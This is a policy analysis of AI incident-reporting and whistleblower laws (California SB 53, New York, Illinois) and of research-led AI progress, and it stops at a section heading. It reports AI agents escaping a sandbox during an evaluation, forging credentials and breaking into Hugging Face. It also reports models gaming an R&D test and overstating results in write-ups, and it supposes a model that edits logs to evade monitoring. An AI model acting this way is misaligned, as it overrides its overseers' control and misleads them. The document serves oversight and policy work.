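# Incident reporting and whistleblower channels inside AI companies as hedges against research-led AI progress

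## Research-led and deployment-led AI progress, and what outsiders can see of each

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and know far more about them than any government does. Lawmakers in the United States have tried to narrow this gap through incident reporting, which requires companies to notify an authority when certain things go wrong, and whistleblower protection, which bars employers from punishing workers who disclose a danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, contains both, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

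How much these channels matter depends partly on where AI has its largest effects. On a research-led path, those effects come from AI speeding up AI research inside the developers, before it is widely used. On a deployment-led (or diffusion-led) path, they come from the gradual adoption of AI across the economy. Nobody knows which path AI is on, but governments have to make rules anyway. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, because early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 largely as a way to produce the missing evidence.

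### The case for research-led progress

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, is one of the most careful versions of the research-led argument. It starts from two sources of AI progress, more computing power and better software. Software here means everything except hardware: training methods, model design, data, and the tools that surround a model. Software already improves fast. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms of 2017 needed about one-eighteenth of the computing power that those of 2012 needed for the same result.

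Suppose AI systems could do everything that a remote researcher at an AI company does. The company could then run far more automated researchers on its existing chips than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers would find better software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, and the cycle would repeat. Diminishing returns would counteract this cycle, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

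Eth and Davidson use one number, *r*, to assess whether software progress would speed up once AI does the research. *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest version, software quality *S* grows as *R^r*, where *R* is cumulative research effort. Once AI does the research, new effort arrives in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate of software is proportional to *R^(r−1)*. Each doubling then comes sooner than the one before if *r* is above 1, and takes longer if *r* is below 1. They conclude from past data on software gains and the growth of research effort that *r* is probably above 1.

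Two obstacles could still prevent this result. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, and could keep doing so. If they are right, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same hardware. Rules that use computing power as a proxy for capability would then quickly become outdated. Eth and Davidson conclude that someone would have to follow the companies' research and evaluate the strongest systems in internal use.

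### The case for deployment-led progress

The economic objection comes from *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It argues that little measured growth comes from research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research for roughly the same, together about a fifth. The US economy also spends around twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A company with an AI able to do human work would therefore earn most by selling it for ordinary jobs.

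Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's work. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too, so mass automation would happen before laboratories were automated, or at the same time.

The two camps disagree less about AI research than their titles suggest. Epoch AI accepts that if thinking were the only input, a runaway software loop would be about as likely as not. They disagree about experiments, which need chips. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for extra experiments, a million automated researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of chips. Economists measure how readily one input replaces another as an elasticity of substitution. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, and Epoch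 AI estimates that a similar value in AI research would stop the loop before software became ten times more efficient. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Ho and Whitfill, also of Epoch AI, say that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and they want experiments to replace the guesswork.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, base a deployment-led view of AI progress on the history of technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term isn't dismissive. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products, and the spread of those products, each of which happens at its own pace. They expect adoption in safety-critical fields to trail capability by decades, because institutions and regulators set the pace of adoption.

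They also doubt the research loop. The 2026 post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, invokes Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computing, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI did half of a research project a hundred times faster and left the other half alone, the project would still take just over half as long as before.

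Epoch AI's economic argument is about where AI's economic value lies, and it does not settle where danger first appears. A model that its developer has never sold adds nothing to national income, but it may still be the best in the world at breaking into computer networks. Someone can therefore hold the deployment-led view of growth and still want to know what models AI companies run internally.

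### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

The most direct test of the research loop is InnovationEval, which Epoch AI described in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI), but no internet access. Each had to think of an idea, build it, run experiments, read the results and try again.

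Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at equal running time. Even that gain seems to have come from older techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, although Fable 5 reported a gain in its write-up. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short, so progress seems to be limited by carrying out good ideas as well as by having them.

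This study covers one task and one human method, and the models that did poorly on it are no longer the newest. It also tests whether models can replace researchers, while most current use is to assist them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines assistance. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot on one narrow engineering task. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a far broader METR assessment, which put recent progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier rate.

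Adoption has also fallen short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the institute sets for an employee. The evidence best fits a middle position, in which AI makes research markedly faster but people still steer it, and neither a self-sustaining loop nor economy-wide automation has arrived. It is too weak to rule out either research-led or deployment-led progress. Experts have not reached a consensus either, though many share a concern about research automation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

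### Internal use, and why the best model may be one nobody outside has met

Internal use (or internal deployment) is a developer's use of its own models within the company, including models it never releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the subject prominent. Its premise is that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

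A developer unavoidably has some lead over the public, because it must finish and test a model before selling it, and its own engineers can use the model in the meantime. The developer mostly decides how long that lead lasts. Serving millions of customers takes chips that research could use, releasing a model lets competitors study it, and a model with strong hacking skills may be too dangerous to sell. If AI research is the most valuable use of a model, the reasons to keep the best one in-house grow with its ability. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the public to see less and less of the systems best at coding and research.

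The internal model may also run with fewer restrictions. Public versions come with filters that block dangerous requests, and staff who want to measure a model's full abilities must turn those filters off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI had disabled such filters for an internal test of hacking skill. The models under test, one of them unreleased, got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

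Safety testing before release does not cover the risks a model poses while it is used only inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such testing with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the product mainly endangers its buyer. A model can do harm before release if it is stolen, if staff misuse it, or if it takes harmful actions on the company's network.

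### What an outsider would need to know

A government official or independent expert who wanted to judge the danger of research-led progress would need five pieces of information about each developer.

1. The capability of the best internal model, including its skill in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and its distance from the best public model.
2. The speed-up of research: how much faster the developer's work goes because of AI, and how many of the decisions people still make.
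3. Failures of containment or oversight, such as a model that leaves its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or evades monitoring. Near-misses belong here too, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
4. The security of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, without the developer's safeguards.
5. Management's response: what the people in charge knew, when they knew it, and whether they paused, repaired or carried on.

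The list overlaps with published proposals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful facts into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It also considers the risks of disclosure. These matter for the first and fourth items on the list, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Arnold and Llerena's questions after the Hugging Face intrusion give an idea of the detail required. They wanted to know how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how long detection took, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and on what terms it would resume testing.

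Ordinary commercial signals reveal little about research-led progress. Sales, prices, reviews, complaints, refunds and user lawsuits exist only for models that have customers. An internal model's quality may show up in the next product, but by then the developer has been using the model for months. Outsiders can see a company buy chips or hire staff, but the same chips could serve customers, train a new model or run automated researchers. Share prices reflect what investors know, and most investors are outsiders too. The victim of an attack may notice it, as Hugging Face did, but a containment failure that stays on the developer's own network has no outside victim. Even when there is an outside victim, disclosure can lag. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months before telling the public that its agents had taken over a German-language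 wiki.

Companies fill some of the gap with voluntary statements, but they choose what to disclose. Anthropic has said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, the technology news site The Decoder reported in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Both may be true if a few human decisions outweigh many small automated ones, but outsiders cannot check this. Independent evaluators can see more, but they work under conditions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

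Outsiders could see more of deployment-led progress. Epoch AI expects its effects to be "diffuse and salient", with visible displacement of workers and disruption of industries. Employers, customers, courts and statistical agencies would each hold part of the evidence, so no single company could keep the main facts to itself. Much of that evidence would still need collecting, and a developer might recognise a pattern across its users before anyone else could.

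### Three ways for information to leave, and what would make them a hedge

A company files an event report after something has happened. The law sets the conditions that trigger the duty to report, and the company initially decides whether an event meets them. Such reports suit containment failures and thefts of model weights. They are useless for a danger that grows without incident, because a model can become twice as capable, and research twice as fast, without any event to report.

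A periodic report is due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it can cover the capability of internal models and how much research has sped up. Arnold and Llerena say the fixed schedule also removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. But a quarterly report may describe a model that the company has already replaced, and the company chooses the wording, as it does in event reports.

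Employee disclosure is the only one of these flows that does not depend on management. A worker who believes the company has hidden an event or written a misleading report can report it to an authority. Such disclosures could cover all five items and may be the only candid source on management's response. But they depend on whether someone with the relevant knowledge recognises the problem, has legal protection and is willing to take the risk.

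A hedge here means a policy whose benefit exceeds its cost whether AI progress turns out to be research-led or deployment-led. This is a stricter test than requiring the average benefit to exceed the cost. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 unit and brings benefits worth 10 if progress is research-led and 0.5 if it is deployment-led. At even odds the expected benefit is 5.25, and a legislator might reasonably vote for it. It would still be a bet on research-led progress, because its cost exceeds its benefit if progress is deployment-led. If the second benefit rose to 1.5, or the cost fell to 0.4, the duty would be a hedge, and a legislator could support it without any view on the odds.

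Reporting takes staff time and carries other risks. Reports can leak trade secrets or security details, many trivial reports can hide a serious one, and a badly written requirement can discourage a company from looking for problems that it would then have to report. The benefits depend on how much the recipient learns that it did not already know. That could be a great deal on the research-led path, but the same report would probably add less if AI's effects come mainly through wide use, because users, journalists and courts could find out more for themselves.

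## Which incidents AI developers must report under state law

Of the three state laws on incident reporting, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026; New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word, so SB 53's text largely determines what incident reports can reveal under all three laws. With one narrow exception, developers must report an event only if it has caused death, injury or enormous damage.

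### Who must report, and about which models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every frontier developer, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

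Developers must report qualifying incidents whether the model that caused them is public or used only by the company's own staff. This makes the duty relevant to research-led progress.

The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but does not require it. If AI makes software much more efficient, as Eth and Davidson expect, more capable models will fall below this threshold. Suppose training a model to a certain level of skill takes 10^27 operations today. After an eighteenfold gain in efficiency, like the one in image recognition, a developer could reach the same level with about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, and incidents involving the new model would not have to be reported. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes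 to the Legislature.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storage and internal use, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

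- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is available in a similar form from a source other than another AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

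The "single incident" condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model committed 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold. The bill's history suggests that the frauds would not count as one incident, though a lawyer could argue that they do. The July 2025 draft covered any "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," and the Legislature later removed "scheme, or course of conduct." That draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. In the same document, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objects that the longer phrase vastly expanded the bill's scope.

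The oversight condition has a similar effect. A criminal who directs a model through each step of a cyberattack provides human oversight, so the attack falls outside that part of the definition no matter how much damage it does. The July draft had also covered models that only assist in a cyberattack.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. The table sets its four kinds beside the July draft.

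| Event | Reportable under SB 53 | Reportable under the July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Only if this results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If harm results | If harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | If this causes death, injury or damage to rights in money or property |
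| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour |

Every incident type in the table except deception requires harm to have happened. For a catastrophic risk that materialises, the natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in the definition, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This excludes a lot of property damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

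Deception is therefore the only route by which a near-miss can become reportable. Five conditions must hold together:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its own developer. A model that fools a customer or another company does not qualify.
3. The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
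5. It happens in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so deception during a test of hacking skill, like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, could still count. The final condition is much harder to meet because it brings in the whole definition of catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge whether the deception shows that a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. A model that deceives its monitors is arguably already evading its developer's control, which is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, so the main dispute is likely to be over the scale of the possible harm. SB 53 gives no baseline for "materially increased" and does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control".

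### Deadlines and the contents of a report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, California's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its report to Cal OES if it learns more.

The 24-hour rule shortens the reporting deadline but applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The committee's *SB 53* analysis of September 2025 uses the discovery that a model has helped someone develop a bioweapon as an example of what developers should report at once. Yet on a literal reading of the final text, a bioweapon that nobody has released has caused no harm, so its discovery is not a critical safety incident and SB 53 would not require the developer to report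 it, though a sensible company would call the police anyway.

The Legislature told Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that covers four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The July draft had only the first three. The question about internal use at least lets Cal OES count the incidents that begin inside companies, but a developer can answer it with just yes or no. The law does not require the developer to describe the model's abilities, what caused the failure, how long it took to notice or what managers did about it. An outsider would need most of these details to judge the danger of research-led progress.

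Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Hardly anyone outside a company would know enough to report an incident on its internal network.

### Three invented cases

Suppose intruders copy the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody has yet used the copy. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft, because it has caused no death or injury. The weights might be worth well over $1 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property, but the theft still isn't a catastrophic risk, because that has to involve something a model does, and here people did the stealing. If the thieves used the model a year later in an attack that killed someone, the theft would become reportable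 once the developer discovered the connection. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it, when the authorities might still have had time to trace the copy.

The case of an internal model that hides its actions is less clear. Suppose a model that writes and runs code for the company's researchers edits a log during ordinary work, so that the monitoring system misses extra computing jobs the model started. The model has deceived its developer and subverted monitoring outside any test for deception, so whether the developer must report this depends on the risk condition. If the model used the hidden jobs to finish its assigned task sooner, the developer could reasonably conclude that no disaster had become materially more likely, and file nothing, but it would struggle to defend that conclusion if the model used them to copy its own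 weights to an outside server. Many real cases would fall between these two, and the company has commercial reasons to decide that it need not report them.

Finally, developers do not have to report an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. If a developer finds that a newly trained model can break into well-defended company networks, two years earlier than it expected, this is not reportable because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm, and the model has deceived no one. The same is true if the new model suddenly doubles the speed of the company's own research. This is the most serious of the three gaps for research-led progress. The developer may describe the new ability in its next regular summary of risks from internal use, or in a public report if it releases the model, but the jump itself does not start any deadline.

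In the findings at the start of SB 53, the Legislature states that timely incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but none of the four kinds of incident is the emergence of a capability. The Legislature also describes incident reporting in the findings as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, which may explain the mismatch.

### New York and Illinois

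New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a lower bar for reporting. The 2025 text published by the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" as one of several kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so developers could have had to report near-misses. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

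Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise replaced much of the bill with California's wording but kept a few of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, the date given in law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

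Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The four kinds of critical safety incident are also the same in all three laws.

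| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
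| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

Because the four kinds of incident are the same in all three states, the stolen weights and the jump in capability would not be reportable in New York or Illinois either. The "reasonable belief" standard could matter for the model that hid its actions. California's deadline runs from discovery, and SB 53 does not specify how certain a developer must be to have discovered an incident. A company could spend weeks investigating whether a deception showed increased catastrophic risk, then argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the facts support a reasonable belief, even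 if the company has not reached a formal conclusion.

Some smaller differences affect internal models. New York's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model that a company built and used entirely in California. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists only three facts that a developer must disclose. The question about internal use appears only in the list of what the state's reporting mechanism must include. The form will probably include that question, but the Act is loosely drafted on internal use, the item that matters most for research-led progress.

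All three states would accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own, but only if the federal standard was at least substantially equivalent and the state agency had designated it.

### Why the bar is so high

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set up a state board to oversee the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security and that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

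Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended in their final report of June 2025 that developers be required to report incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. The group modeled this on other industries and listed near-misses among the things such reporting reveals. SB 53 kept the reporting and transparency parts of this approach but did not revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on risky releases.

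For a few weeks, the bill covered more kinds of incidents. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to add a fifth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model reaches a danger threshold in its developer's own safety protocol for the first time. The unexpectedly skilled hacking model would then have been reportable if its developer had set a threshold for hacking. A jump in research speed might still not have been reportable, because the draft's list of dangerous capabilities covered weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and evading control. The July amendments also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and added the 24-hour rule.

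Amendments in early September removed most of this expansion. They were meant "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis that month. Several kinds of incident now counted only if actual harm occurred. The Legislature also removed the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed the fifth kind of incident. The analysis lists 13 ways the bill had narrowed, but it does not mention this removal separately or explain it.

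Opponents had made several arguments against a broad duty:

- **Vague triggers.** The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, warned that companies might face investigation over what a model could enable, when it had not demonstrably done anything.
- **Lack of control.** The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that a developer cannot feasibly report incidents involving systems that other companies have built on its model and now run themselves.
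- **Burden.** The same coalition argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive.
- **Secrecy.** It also feared for trade secrets and security, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk summaries that developers would have to send to Cal OES.

These arguments are much stronger against some of the deleted provisions than others, and strongest against the one on deception. An AI system that writes code might gloss over a failed check many times a day, and under the July wording each case could arguably have required its own report. Cal OES would then have had to find the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Some threshold for seriousness was reasonable, but the one the Legislature chose is so high that it may exclude nearly everything.

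The objections are weak for stolen weights. The July wording was too broad, since "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opened a file without permission, but the Legislature could have limited the duty to cases in which someone outside the company obtained the weights. Such a theft is rare and easy to recognise, and the company would already be investigating it, so a short notice to the state would add little work. If a theft must be reported only after it has led to death or injury, the report loses almost all of its value as a warning.

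Reporting that a model had crossed a threshold would also have taken little work. According to the July analysis, Google and OpenAI were already publishing how close their models had come to their own thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A duty to report the first crossing would have required one notice per threshold. The secrecy objection has more force here, because the abilities of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors. However, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the remaining danger is a leak or a break-in at Cal OES. The one real weakness of the duty is that a company could have delayed its report by setting its thresholds high.

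Political feasibility probably explains the result better than any one of these arguments. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and the narrower SB 53 won the support of Anthropic, a company it would regulate. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices many developers already followed, and that without it competition might push them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes.

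Lowering the reporting threshold in California would now take another statute. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no general power to add new kinds of incident. New York's new office, by contrast, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require reports of stolen weights or other near-misses, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that it restores a reporting trigger the legislature had given up.

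## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the reporting laws

The first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty came in July 2026, a little over six months after the law took effect. During an internal evaluation of hacking skill, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Within six weeks the public knew a great deal about the episode, but not because any state law had required a report.

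### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates come from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) gave a first account on 21 July and updated it a week later. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a long technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted a June alert, described in that report, that staff had not acted on.

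| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet when they should not have | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity; on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and let the evaluation continue | The on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage and began repairs | The security responders, whose leaders did not grasp that agents were communicating |
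| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement | The public knew of an AI-driven attack, but not whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents, and a day later to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public, in outline |
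| 26 August | OpenAI published its full account | The public learned of the warnings in May and June |

For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source. It could describe thousands of the intruder's actions but could not tell whether the model behind them was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. Only the model's developer, OpenAI, could answer that, and it had not yet connected its agents to the attack. Those agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

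The longer delay was inside OpenAI. Some of its staff had seen the behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what those colleagues had seen. OpenAI now says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. If a law's reporting deadline runs from when "the developer" discovers an incident, the law must specify whose knowledge counts, because in this case a research team, the on-call staff and the security leaders each knew different things.

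The deadlines would have mattered too. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. The 72-hour deadline that will apply in New York and Illinois from January would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the intrusion began. But a deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the problem. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which did not cover these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

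OpenAI added on 28 July that the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype it never intended to sell. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new frontier model when they release it, so that requirement would never have applied to this one. Customers would never have used the model either, and the public learned about it because of the intrusion.

### The four reportable kinds, applied to the facts

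Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so the episode was not reportable under SB 53 as unauthorised access to model weights or as loss of control. The news publication Transformer nevertheless called it "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control".

No catastrophic risk had materialised either. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. The breach was serious for a company, but there is no sign that it cost anything close to $1 billion.

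The remaining kind is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law at the institute LawAI, considered it in July and found each condition debatable.

The first question is whether the models used deceptive techniques. They had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July no public account showed whether they had tried to hide their efforts. OpenAI's August account reports that agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which strengthens the case for deception because forged credentials are meant to mislead whatever checks them. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but that does not show they tried to conceal it.

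The law's condition about evaluations exempts only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exemption more broadly than the text does, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

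The last condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most gains in capability raise the possible consequences of a model's actions, and that an incident with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. There is a respectable argument that the incident did meet the condition, because autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control are both on SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. But a company's lawyers would probably advise that no report was due, and that advice would be defensible.

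The state reached the same conclusion as KQED, though that conclusion does not depend on KQED's reading of the exception. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full account. Unless the company had briefed Cal OES privately, the agency was applying a test about deception and risk without the best evidence on either.

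Arnold and Llerena object to this circularity in particular. Whether an incident involved deception, or showed a greater danger to the public, often becomes clear only after an investigation. A reporting duty is supposed to start that investigation, but under SB 53 the duty applies only once much of the answer is known.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the intrusion. It applied to loss of control that damaged someone's rights in money or property, and Hugging Face had lost private data and had to rebuild compromised machines. OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, counting from the day it made the connection, but its role had been public for two weeks by then. A broader duty would have added almost nothing to what Californians could read in the news about this incident, given how short the state's form is. The value of such a duty depends on what companies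 do when nobody else is likely to discover an incident.

### What would have come out without an outside victim

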